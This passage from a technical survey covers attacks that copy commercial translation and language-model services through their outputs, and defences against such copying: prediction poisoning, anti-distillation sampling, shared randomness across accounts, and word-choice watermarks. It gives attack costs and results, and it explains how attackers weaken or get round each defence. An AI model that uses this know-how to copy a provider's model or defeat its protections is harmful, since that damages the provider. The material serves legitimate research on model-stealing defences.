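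Provable robustness would remove the guesswork by defining a set of allowed changes and proving that none of them can cause a particular failure. If each word in a 25-word sentence has five possible substitutes, there are 6^25 versions, or about 28 billion billion, which is too many to test. A proof therefore has to calculate limits on what the model could do across the whole set. These limits tend to get looser with every layer of a network, and a translation model adds further uncertainty with each token it writes, because every later token depends on that token.

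It is also hard to state what the proof should guarantee. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should give the same answer when a synonym replaces a word, but a translation often should change when its source does. The provider would therefore have to settle for a narrower guarantee, such as that a negation never disappears. Even that guarantee would cover only the listed substitutions, not a sentence the attacker adds or a new text the attacker writes.

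## Combining several services to outperform each of them

Wallace and colleagues' copies of Google, Bing and Systran came close to the originals but did not outperform them. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) asked whether a copy could outperform its victim. They thought this might be possible on a kind of text the victim was not built for, especially if the copy learned from several services at once.

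A translation model's quality depends heavily on the kind of text it was trained on. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, trained a German–English model on legal text alone. It scored 59.0 BLEU on other legal text and 2.7 on the Koran. A general model trained on five kinds of text, including law, scored 57.2 on law. A specialist copy therefore has the most to gain over the victim when the victim was trained on little of the attacker's kind of text, but an attacker can't be sure that this is true of a commercial service.

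### Two changes to the attack

The attacker first changes the queries, sending sentences from the field that the copy will work in rather than whatever monolingual text is easy to find. Suppose a service translates the German "Absatz" in legislation correctly as "paragraph" eight times in ten, and as "sales" the other two. A copy trained only on legislation learns that "paragraph" is much more likely, and may end up using it every time. The copy can't correct a mistake that the service always makes, because the right translation never appears in its training data.

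Another service might supply that answer, which is the reason for the second change. The attacker sends each sentence to K services and trains the copy on all the translations, using the average loss

L = (1/K) × [ℓ(y₁) + ℓ(y₂) + … + ℓ(y_K)]

where ℓ(y₁) is the copy's cross-entropy loss on the first service's translation, and so on. In practice, Xu and colleagues put all the translations into one training set, so each source sentence appears once for every service.

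Training on the outputs of several services works something like a vote. If two services write "room" and a third writes "space", the loss is lowest when the copy gives "room" a probability of two thirds. With only two services, a disagreement is a tie, and the copy's choice depends on what it has learned from similar sentences. Pooling also makes the training data less consistent, and consistency is part of what makes machine translations easy to learn from.

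Engineers had already used both ideas on their own models. In almost half of the papers that de Gibert and colleagues reviewed, teacher and student had the same number of parameters, so researchers often had a purpose other than making the model smaller, such as adapting it to a new field. *Ensemble Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that a student did not improve when it trained only on translations from a single teacher identical to itself, but gained 1.4 BLEU when the teacher was a combination of six models.

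### What the theory promises

Xu and colleagues support their method with a theorem on domain adaptation, the problem of making a model work on a different kind of text from the kind it learned on. In words, it is:

error on the new text ≤ error on the old text + 2 × distance between the two kinds of text + disagreement

In the original theorem, which Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) restate in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, the last term measures how far the correct answers differ between the two kinds of text. The German "Gericht", for example, usually means a court in legislation and a dish in a cookbook. Xu and colleagues replace this term with the disagreement between the victim and the copy, which the attacker can reduce by sending the victim text of the new kind and training the copy on its answers.

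This limits how bad the copy can be, but it doesn't explain why the copy should beat the victim. A perfect copy would have zero disagreement with the victim and so would score exactly the same.

The limit is also very loose. The theorem measures distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of text give to any one set of sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Few sentences from European legislation appear in a newspaper, so the distance between law and news is probably close to 1, and the middle term is close to 2. But the theorem covers models that answer yes or no, whose error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Wang and colleagues warn that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate, and they give a second version of the theorem that uses a milder measure. The case for the attack therefore depends on the experiments.

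### Results on laboratory victims

Xu and colleagues trained two German-to-English victim models on WMT14, the public data that Wallace and colleagues had used for their queries. They then copied these models using legal text and translations of the Koran. For comparison, they trained other models on human translations of the same text.

| Model | BLEU on legal text | BLEU on the Koran |
|---|---|---|
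| First victim | 23.33 | 9.82 |
| Second victim | 24.33 | 10.33 |
| Copy of the first | 23.82 | 10.04 |
| Copy of the second | 25.48 | 10.30 |
| Copy of both | 25.74 | 10.48 |
| Trained on human translations | 38.52 | 19.49 |

The paper says that every copy beat its victim, but the second victim's copy scored 0.03 points below its victim on the Koran. That difference is too small to mean anything, and so is the pooled copy's lead of 0.15 over the better victim. The results on legal text are stronger, with copies of single victims gaining 0.49 and 1.15 points and the pooled copy beating the better victim by 1.41. Most of that lead came from changing the text, since pooling added only 0.26 to the better single copy's score.

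Human translations were far more useful. On legal text, the pooled copy closed about a tenth of the gap between the better victim and the model trained on human translations. On the Koran, it closed less than 2%. An attacker interested in European law could download the human translations for free, as the researchers did, and train a much better model without querying any service. The experiment is more relevant to fields where no such translations exist.

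Repeated sentences may have exaggerated that gap, however. Aharoni and Goldberg examined a widely used German–English collection that includes both kinds of text. When they allowed only one translation per sentence, its Koran section shrank from 533,128 pairs to 17,982. In one earlier split of the data, 97.45% of the Koran test sentences and 48.3% of the legal ones also appeared in the training set. Xu and colleagues used about 579,000 Koran sentences and do not mention removing duplicates. If their data had the same problem, the models trained on human translations had many of the test answers in their training data. The copies were trained on the victims' translations instead, though possibly of the same German sentences.

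Another test shows how quickly the benefit of adding victims runs out. The researchers split the WMT14 data into four parts, trained a victim on each, and copied the victims using legal text.

| Victims copied | Victims' BLEU | Copy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One, trained on a quarter of the data | 20.68 to 21.01 | 21.67 to 22.60 |
| Two of these | – | 22.87 |
| All four | – | 22.97 |
| One, trained on all the data | 23.33 | 23.82 |

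Going from two victims to four added 0.10. Xu and colleagues conclude that several weak models together can catch up with a strong one. That was true in their parallel test on classifying film reviews, but here the copy of all four victims still scored below the single victim trained on everything. The four had the same architecture and similar training text, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. A copy may gain more from combining services from different companies.

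### Results on Google and Bing

The researchers then repeated the attack on the two commercial services. They trained each copy five times, and the scores below are averages.

| Model | Legal text | Cost of queries | Koran | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 30.43 | – | 14.31 | – |
| Bing | 34.22 | – | 13.24 | – |
| Copy of Google | 31.99 | $6,822 | 14.63 | $1,211 |
| Copy of Bing | 35.45 | $3,396 | 13.71 | $590 |
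| Copy of both | 34.94 | $10,218 | 15.25 | $1,801 |

This time every copy of a single service beat its victim, by 1.56 and 1.23 points on legal text and by 0.32 and 0.47 on the Koran. Scores had standard deviations of only 0.05 to 0.11 across the five runs, so luck in training doesn't explain the gains. Different test sentences might still change the smaller gains.

Pooling helped on the Koran, where the copy of both services scored 0.94 points higher than Google, the better of the two. It hurt on legal text, where the pooled copy still beat Bing but scored 0.51 points lower than a copy of Bing alone, which cost a third as much. The researchers attribute this to the gap between the services, as Google was almost four points behind Bing on law. The averaged loss weights both services equally, so the weaker one reduces the benefit of learning from the stronger. An attacker could avoid this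 by first testing the services on a few hundred sentences translated by hand. At the $0.80 per sentence that Xu and colleagues assume for human translation, 500 sentences would cost $400, compared with about $1.6 million for the whole legal set.

The paper's largest gains came in classifying the sentiment of financial news, not in translation. Google's accuracy on this task was 68.35% and IBM's was 58.73%, while a copy of both reached 89.82% after fewer than 2,000 queries. Both services were poor at the task, so the copy had much more room to improve than in translation.

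Training on two services probably makes the copy less faithful to either one, so this attack is more useful to a competitor who wants to sell legal translation than to someone looking for a victim's errors. But customers may not notice a lead of one or two BLEU points.

### How much of the gain comes from mBART

The laboratory copies were ordinary Transformers, but the copies of Google and Bing started from mBART, the predecessor of the mBART50 model that TransFool attacked. *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook researchers trained mBART on a large amount of web text in 25 languages. They masked 35% of the words, shuffled the sentences, and trained the model to restore the original. The attacker's copies had therefore learned a good deal of German and English before they were trained on any stolen translations.

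Liu and colleagues measured how much this head start helps by training translation models with and without it. The three cases below used roughly as much data as the attacks on Google and Bing, which used 579,000 sentences for the Koran and two million for law.

| Language pair | Sentence pairs | Without pretraining | With mBART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 608,000 | 34.0 | 37.8 | 3.8 |
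| Estonian–English | 1.94 million | 22.6 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| Lithuanian–English | 2.11 million | 18.1 | 22.4 | 4.3 |

All three gains are more than twice the largest lead that a copy of a single service had over its victim, which was 1.56 points for the copy of Google on legal text. Pretraining could therefore explain that entire lead, and without it the copies might have scored below their victims. The comparison is rough, because the models that showed these gains learned other languages and were trained on human translations. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining also helps between English and German, but that it helps less as the data grows, especially beyond ten million pairs.

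The laboratory results suggest that pretraining explains only part of the lead over Google and Bing. The copies in those experiments did not use mBART, yet they gained up to 1.15 points on legal text, or 1.85 when the victim had trained on a quarter of the data. They gained almost nothing on the Koran. A reasonable guess is that the new kind of text accounts for some of the lead on law, and mBART for most of the lead on the Koran.

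The researchers could have settled this with a control experiment, training an ordinary Transformer on the translations they had already paid for. They mention in a footnote that mBART worked better than ordinary Transformers, but they give no figures. It would also help to know how well mBART does after training on free human translations such as WMT14, which an attacker can use without querying any service.

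The source of the improvement matters more to the provider than to an attacker, since anyone can download mBART. If a copy is better because it specialises, the provider can cover more fields, as Xu and colleagues recommend. If it is better because it started from a better model, the lead should disappear once the provider adopts similar pretraining, and Google and Microsoft now offer translation by large language models. Xu and colleagues also suggest adding noise to outputs as a defence, but they tested this only on sentiment classifiers, not on translation.

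### Picking the best answer instead of averaging

Newer methods could avoid the problem that pooling had with legal text. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, had two language models translate English Wikipedia articles into Slovene. They ranked each pair of translations using simple rules and automatic quality scores, then trained one of the models to prefer the better translation. The trained model beat both original models, by about 0.04 and 0.02 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality.

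The researchers had permission to use both models, but the method needs only the text of the translations, so it should also work on Google and Bing. The weaker service would then contribute only where its translation scored higher. However, the method relies on automatic scores, and a fluent mistranslation of a legal term might still score well.

An attacker could also merge the services' translations before training the copy. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) presents a model that combines several translations of a text into a better one. Its developers use it while translating, but an attacker who did the same would have to keep paying the services for every new text. The attacker could instead use it only to prepare the training data, which would give the copy a single consistent translation of each sentence to learn from.

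A specialised copy would face stronger competition today. *Learning from Many Voices* (2024) includes results comparing more recent commercial models with a smaller model specialised in translating French literature into English. The specialised model, which learned from existing translations rather than by copying a service, scored 44.3 BLEU. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same, while GPT 5.4 Pro scored 48.5. All the open-weight language models in the comparison scored lower than the specialised model.

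## Altering translations to spoil the copy

Most sentences have several acceptable translations, so a provider can choose which one to return. Wallace and colleagues proposed a defence in which the provider's system sometimes replaces its usual translation with another good one that is misleading as training data for a copy.

The idea, which researchers call prediction poisoning, came from classifiers that return a probability for each category. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a provider that returns a weighted average of the true probabilities and a second set chosen to mislead a student. More weight on the second set gives more protection but less accurate answers. A translation service returns words, which can't be averaged this way, so it has to pick a different sentence.

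### Pointing the training the wrong way

During training, each translation produces a gradient, which sets the direction in which the copy's weights will move. Let g be the gradient from the victim's original translation and g′ the gradient from an alternative. The defence looks for the alternative with the largest angle between the two, which it gets from their cosine:

cos(angle) = (g · g′) / (length of g × length of g′)

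Suppose the copy has only two weights, g is (1, 0) and g′ is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, so the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees. A training step based on the alternative moves the first weight only 60% as far as it should, and also moves the second weight, which should not change. At 90 degrees the step would make no progress in the right direction, and beyond 90 it would undo some of what the copy had learned.

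For classifiers, a provider can calculate how each change in the probabilities would change the gradient's direction, and the original method searched approximately for the largest angle. Wallace and colleagues could not use this search because a translation model chooses each token from 5,000 to 50,000 options, which makes the calculation too large. Instead, they generated a list of translations and picked from it. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later replaced the approximate search for classifiers with an algorithm that provably finds the best answer to a closely related problem.

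### How the victim picks a translation

The victim first translates the sentence as usual, then generates 100 alternatives, 20 by each of five methods. Two methods are beam search and a variant that favours translations unlike one another. The other three draw tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. One draws from the whole vocabulary, one from the ten most probable tokens, and one from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

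The next step removes alternatives that stray too far from the original. The victim computes each one's BLEU score with its own original translation as the reference, and discards those below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90. In an example from the paper, the victim translates a German sentence as "other places in the country had similar rooms". The BLEU formula, with the full stop counted as a token, gives these scores for three alternatives:

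| Alternative | BLEU against the original | Thresholds it passes |
|---|---|---|
| some other places in the country had similar rooms | 88 | 70 and 80 |
| other sites in the country had similar rooms | 75 | 70 |
| another place in the country had similar rooms | 73 | 70 |

The first two translations are reasonable. The third wrongly turns a plural into a singular, yet it scores almost the same as the second. A BLEU threshold limits how many words change, but it doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

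The victim then needs the gradients for the remaining alternatives. These depend on the weights of the attacker's copy, which the victim doesn't have and which change throughout training. Wallace and colleagues instead used ten versions of a Transformer, each saved after a different pass through the training data. They looked for translations with a large angle across all ten, hoping these would also mislead a copy they had never seen.

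Finally, the victim returns the alternative with the largest angle if that angle is above the average for a set of validation sentences. If it isn't, or if no alternative passes the BLEU threshold, the victim returns the original. It returned the original for 71.1% of sentences at a threshold of 70, 62.3% at 80 and 72.8% at 90, so most translations stayed the same even at the loosest threshold. Oddly, the victim kept more originals at 70 than at 80, perhaps because a looser threshold lets in more unusual translations, which raises the average angle and so the cut-off.

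### The effect on the copy

Wallace and colleagues tested the defence on their German-to-English TED talk models, using a copy with the same architecture and German training sentences as the victim. At one setting, the victim's score on validation data fell by 0.8 BLEU, from 34.6 to 33.8, and the copy's fell by 1.8, from 34.5 to 32.7. The victim's lead therefore grew from 0.1 to 1.1 points, whereas simply offering a worse translation system would have lowered both scores by about the same amount. The researchers call this a small competitive advantage, which seems fair.

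The defence had a larger effect on how closely the copy resembled the victim. The last column of this table is derived from the paper's figures.

| BLEU threshold | Copy against victim (BLEU) | Attacks that transfer | Share of added transfer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38% | – |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% | 21% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% | 32% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% | 42% |

At thresholds of 80 and 70, the copy's score fell below the 62.1 reached by two Transformers that differ only in random seed. The paper doesn't specify whether it compared the copy with the victim's original translations or the altered ones. If it used the altered ones, some of the drop comes from the victim's changed wording.

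It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the angles. Three of the five methods draw tokens at random, and text produced that way is less consistent and harder for a copy to learn from. Returning any alternative above the BLEU threshold, without computing gradients, might therefore also have made the copy worse. Wallace and colleagues don't report that comparison. If random alternatives worked nearly as well, a provider could skip the part of the method that takes the most computation.

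### The effect on attacks

The transfer figures come from the malicious nonsense attack, which scrambles a sentence while trying to keep its translation the same. The researchers ran the attack on the copies, using 400 sentences from the validation set, and then tried the scrambled sentences on the victim. Without the defence, 38% of them transferred.

Not all of that 38% was due to copying, since 11.5% of attacks also transferred between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the data. Copying therefore added about 26.5 percentage points. At a threshold of 90 the defence removed 5.5 of those points:

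(38 − 32.5) / (38 − 11.5) = 5.5 / 26.5 ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives 32% at 80 and 42% at 70, which is the basis for Wallace and colleagues' claim that the defence prevents about 20% to 40% of the additional errors. They describe the 11.5% baseline as very rough. The two models behind it were each trained on a separate half of the data, and models trained on the same talks might well share more attacks. If the true baseline were 20%, the defence would have prevented 31% to 61% of the added transfer. With 400 sentences, the drop from 38% to 32.5% could be chance, but the drop to 27% is too large for that.

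An attacker cares more about the remaining success rate. An attacker needs an average of 2.6 attempts per success at 38% and 3.7 at 27%. The difference matters mainly to someone who needs a particular sentence to fail.

### What the defence costs

The provider can't tell which requests come from an attacker, so it has to alter translations for honest customers too. The loss of 0.8 BLEU is an average over all sentences. Most sentences don't change, so those that do must lose more, perhaps two or three points each. Some of this loss is harmless, since BLEU also penalises good synonyms. But a customer who receives "another place" instead of "other places" gets a worse translation only because the provider wanted to mislead an attacker.

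The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. For each sentence, the victim has to generate 100 extra translations, then compute gradients for the original and for every alternative that passes the threshold. With ten stand-in models, that can mean up to 1,010 gradients. Wallace and colleagues point out that this work can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but leaves the total computation unchanged. A commercial service translates enormous amounts of text cheaply, and it is hard to see how it could afford this for every request. It could reserve the defence for suspicious accounts, but it would first need a reliable way to identify them.

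One advantage of altering translations is that the provider never has to find the copy. A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden pattern that helps identify a copy after the attacker has made it.

The test was also narrow. The attacker had the advantage of using the victim's own German sentences, but the defender benefited because the copy and the ten stand-ins were all Transformers. Wallace and colleagues didn't test the defence against a convolutional copy, Europarl queries or a copy that started from a pretrained model. They also didn't test it on a system as large as a commercial one.

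### An attacker who expects altered translations

The attacker in this test trained on every translation as it arrived. An attacker who knew about the defence could collect more text, since the defence leaves most translations unchanged and the rest mostly correct. They could also give less weight to translations that look unusual, or use translations from a second service, which would not share the first one's distortions. Starting from a model already trained on both languages would also make the copy depend less on the victim.

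Each of these options has drawbacks, and nobody has measured how well they work against this defence. Later defences for large language models rely on the same idea, and the evidence on those defences is better.

### Anti-distillation sampling

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model trained on this reasoning can learn to solve similar problems. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to make this text less useful to a student. Their method changes how the teacher chooses each token, whereas Wallace and colleagues chose between finished translations.

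Like the translation defence, it needs a stand-in for the attacker's model, which the researchers call a proxy student. The provider first computes the gradient of the proxy's loss on the task it wants to protect, such as solving maths problems. It then makes a second copy of the proxy and nudges its weights very slightly in the direction that makes it worse. For each possible next token, it compares the two:

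Δ(token) = [log p(token | nudged proxy) − log p(token | proxy)] / size of the nudge

If the worse proxy finds a token more likely than the ordinary proxy does, Δ is positive, and training on that token should push a student towards being worse. The teacher then chooses its next token using the score

log p(token | teacher) / τ + λ × Δ(token)

where τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that Δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. With τ at 1 and λ at 0.3, the probabilities become about 0.45 and 0.55, so the teacher now slightly prefers the token that is worse for a student.

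The nudged copy saves a great deal of computation. The direct approach would be to train the proxy on each of tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position and measure how much its loss changed. Savani and colleagues show that, for very small steps, the comparison above gives the same answer for all the tokens at once. It requires running each of the two proxies once per token and computing no new gradients, so it would take far less computation than the Berkeley search.

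They tested it on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), using a student from a different model family than the proxy. In one comparison, the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, while students trained on its text did worse than if they hadn't trained on it. When the researchers instead raised the temperature to make the teacher's output more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before students did as badly.

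But a correct answer can come with very strange text. At a teacher accuracy of about 71%, one published response to a question about a painter's income begins with fragments such as "XML-Rpc" and the repeated word "fiber", followed by a statement that it can't help with sales calculations and then a correct solution. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produces incoherent sentences and loops of repeated tokens, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the output can switch to another language in the middle of an English problem. Both papers propose versions of the method whose output reads more naturally.

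A maths student who only wants the final number might put up with this, but in translation the text is the product, so any damage to the text makes the product worse. A service that switched to a third language halfway through a contract would lose its customers. Savani and colleagues didn't test their method on translation, and a provider that tried it would probably have to keep λ so low that the method gave little protection.

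### Tests against better students

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the training examples that seem most helpful and sends no new queries. They also tried a defence that needs less computation. It multiplies the teacher's probabilities by those of a smaller model, which makes the teacher avoid tokens to which only it assigns a high probability. The table gives their results on GSM8K.

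| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Anti-distillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| Mixing with a smaller model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

Anti-distillation sampling works much better against an ordinary student than against an adaptive one. The ordinary student loses 23 points while the teacher loses five, but the adaptive student loses only about as much as the teacher. The provider then gains almost nothing, and it takes nearly three times as long to answer. The defence that needs less computation does slightly better, but it would suit translation badly. It makes the teacher less likely to choose the words that a weaker service would get wrong, and customers pay a good service to get those words right.

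*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying how much the attacker could do. Simple clean-up of the collected text and more queries recovered much of what the student had lost. The paper also points out that if a defence makes answers so bad that honest users have to ask again, an attacker can reasonably be expected to do the same. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning after the copying almost closed the gap unless the defence was strong enough to ruin the teacher's own answers.

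Other ways of altering the text have had mixed results. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of several defences on three benchmarks, against an attacker who made no attempt to get round them. Only one of the 27 combinations gave substantial protection. Removing the model's reasoning on maths problems and returning just the answer cut the student's score to 46% of what it would have been without the defence. In the other 26 combinations, the score stayed between 93% and 103%. A translation service can't use this defence because it has no reasoning to withhold.

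*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives more encouraging results from rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. It reports that the teacher became more accurate, while students fell close to random guessing on one multiple-choice test. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning much less useful to read. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning and reports that an older paraphrasing program did not remove the effect. Both papers alter reasoning that leads to a separate answer, whereas in a translation the customer would see the change of wording or style.

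### A version that leaves each answer alone

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) claim to avoid any harm to honest users. Their method changes the random numbers that the model uses to choose between tokens, but leaves the model's probabilities the same.

Normally every request gets fresh random numbers, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Under this defence, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers. An account's first question about train timetables gets the same random numbers as every other account's first question in that group, and its second question gets a new set. A user with a single account therefore sees the normal range of answers, but answers combined from many accounts repeat one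 another.

The paper's theory is clearest in a simplified case where users request a sample without typing a question. An attacker who makes 20,000 requests from each of 50 accounts would normally get a million independent samples, but under the defense all 50 accounts receive the same 20,000. The theoretical limit on the student's error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, so the defense makes it about seven times larger (√50 ≈ 7.1). The attacker loses less when users type real questions, because different questions have different answers even when the random numbers match.

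Diao and colleagues tested image generation, maths and programming, the last with HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. For the language experiments, they sent the teacher each training question and nine rewordings of it, and gave versions in the same group the same random numbers 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before copying | Copy, ordinary sampling | Copy, shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
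| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed between 19% and 44% of the students' gains from copying and did not reduce accuracy, but every student still improved a good deal. In the image tests, the damage was severe when the random numbers were identical across accounts and the grouping was perfect, but slight when both were only 70% reliable.

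The defence is "lossless" only for one account at a time, so an organisation that legitimately uses many accounts would see less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest offering such users a separate route without the defence. They also acknowledge that an attacker who worked out how the provider groups questions could arrange queries to avoid the repetition, which would be difficult but is not formally ruled out.

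They didn't test the method on translation, where it would probably achieve little. It makes answers less varied, but a translation service already tends to return its most probable translation, with little or no randomness to share. Less variety would also suit an attacker, since a student learns more easily from consistent translations. Attackers need translations of many different sentences rather than several versions of each, and different sentences get different translations whatever the random numbers are. A language model that samples its translations would have more randomness for the defence to share, but the attacker's sentences would still differ.

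The defence also assumes that the attacker needs many accounts, because one account sending so many queries would attract attention. But Microsoft's usage limits would let a single account translate, in less than a day, all the English text that Wallace and colleagues sent to Google. An attacker with one account would receive translations of the same quality and variety as an honest customer would.

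## Marking translations by word choice

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. It can plant something in its output that other models are unlikely to produce by themselves, then look for it in the output of a suspected copy. Two early examples from Google became public in 2011: a trap for a rival search engine and a hidden mark in machine translations.

### The trap for Bing

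Journalist Danny Sullivan's Search Engine Land article *Google* describes how the trap came about. In 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Bing handled rare misspellings surprisingly well. When someone typed "torsoraphy", Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed a Wikipedia page first. Bing didn't correct the spelling but listed the same page first.

Google then made up about 100 searches that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its results for each. In December, about 20 engineers ran these searches at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked on the planted pages. Two weeks later, some of those pages began to appear on Bing for the same searches. This happened for between seven and nine of the roughly 100 searches.

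Only Google's trick connected the pages to the nonsense words, so coincidence can't explain even one match. But the two companies disagreed about what the matches proved. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi denied that Bing copied anyone's results. He said that Bing learned from anonymous records of its customers' browsing, which were one of more than a thousand inputs to its rankings, and he compared Google's experiment to click fraud. In Search Engine Land's *Bing*, a follow-up article, Microsoft said that Bing tracked what people clicked on after searching on many websites and had no signal specific to Google. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's rankings, called Bing's practice cheating but hesitated to call it illegal.

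Matt Cutts, also of Google, compared the trap to a map maker's fake street, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Execs Tussle over Bing Accusations*. A fake street on a rival's map shows where the information came from, but not how the rival got it or whether the rival did anything wrong. Hidden marks in translations have the same limitation.

A translation service could set traps too, by giving wrong answers to a few queries and checking whether a suspect repeats them. He, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* that this would be expensive. The provider would have to alter some answers for every customer and keep a record of each one. It might then have to send millions of these queries to each suspect and pay the suspect's fees. The provider would not need these records if it put a pattern in all of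 its output.

### A mark for a system's own translations

Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, designed a similar pattern for a different purpose. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, which trained its translation system partly on text from web pages that existed in two languages. Websites that used automatic translation tools supplied much of this text, including 50.6% of the Tagalog–English text and 44.5% of the Hindi–English text that the researchers had collected from the web. A system that trains on its own old translations relearns its old mistakes, so the researchers wanted to recognise those translations and discard them.

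Their method uses a hash function, which turns text into a string of ones and zeros. The string looks random, but the same text always gives the same string. The system generated 100 possible translations of each sentence and, from those nearly as good as the best, chose one whose string had many ones. In unmarked text, about half of the digits should be ones. If 560 of a document's 1,000 digits were ones, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 1 in 12,000.

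The researchers set the test to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text. At a loss of 0.2 BLEU, it recognised 85% of the marked French text and more than 90% of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. But editing one word of a sentence changes its whole string. The researchers therefore also tried hashing every run of three to five words, so that an edit would affect only the runs that contained it. This reduced the share of marked French text recognised from 85% to 77%.

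Hashing single words would resist editing even better, but it makes the test unreliable. A few words, such as "the", make up a large part of any text, and each gets the same digits every time. If those digits are mostly ones, much unmarked text looks marked. Venugopal and colleagues found heavily biased error rates with single words and didn't use them in their main experiments.

### One fixed choice per word

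He et al. wanted to detect copied models, which is harder than detecting copied text because an imitation model generates its own sentences. The mark therefore has to be a pattern that the model learns in training. They chose a preference for one word over its synonyms.

The provider first ranks the adjectives in its training text by frequency. Starting with the most common, it looks up each one in the English WordNet and takes the last M synonyms listed, which tend to be rare. It skips any adjective with fewer than M synonyms and continues until it has enough groups of words. He et al. left out nouns and verbs because their different forms often made the substitutions fail.

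A secret hash function then turns each group into a whole number. The provider divides this number by M + 1, the size of the group, and uses the remainder to pick a word. Suppose the group is "great", "grand" and "outstanding", so M is 2, and the hash gives 3,704. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which picks the third word, "outstanding", because the program counts from zero. The service then writes "outstanding" wherever its model produces any of the three. For another group the remainder might be 0, and the service would keep the ordinary word.

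He and colleagues also tried a version that uses American and British spellings, in which the hash might select the British "colour" but the American "center". Here M is 1 because each word has only one alternative.

### Counting the matches

To test a suspect, the provider sends it a set of sentences and finds every word in the translations that belongs to one of the groups. The hit ratio is the share of these words that match the provider's secret choice:

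hit ratio = k / n

where n is the number of words from the groups and k is the number that match. A high ratio is suspicious, but three matches out of three could easily be luck. He and colleagues therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this unusual if the suspect were innocent. They assume that an innocent model matches each time with probability p = 1/(M + 1), as if it picked a word from the group at random. The probability of k or more matches is then

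P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where the sum runs from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i words match. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the probability of heads in a series of coin tosses. The test doubles the result because it also treats a surprisingly low number of matches as evidence.

Suppose M is 2 and the provider finds 20 words from its groups, of which 18 match. Guessing at random would give about seven matches. The probability of 18 or more is

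(190 × 4 + 20 × 2 + 1) / 3^20 = 801 / 3,486,784,401 ≈ 0.00000023

The three terms count the ways to get 18, 19 and 20 matches. Doubling the answer gives a p-value of about 4.6 in ten million.

### Does the copy learn the habit?

He and colleagues trained a German-to-English victim model on WMT14, marked its translations, and trained copies on them, using the same architecture and German sentences as for the victim. They then tested the copies on 200 sentences. They also adapted the 2011 method to this test, counting a sentence as a match if its bit string had more ones than zeros. The BLEU scores in the table appear to be those of the copies.

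| Mark | Hit ratio | Expected by chance | p-value | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about chance | – | above 0.1 | 30.3 |
| 2011 method, single words | 0.65 | 0.50 | below 10⁻⁴ | 29.6 |
| 2011 method, pairs of words | 0.64 | 0.50 | below 10⁻⁴ | 29.8 |
| 2011 method, runs of three | 0.54 | 0.50 | above 0.1 | 30.0 |
| 2011 method, whole sentences | 0.54 | 0.50 | above 0.1 | 30.2 |
| Spelling | 1.00 | 0.50 | below 10⁻⁴ | 29.8 |
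| Synonyms, M = 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | below 10⁻⁴ | 30.2 |
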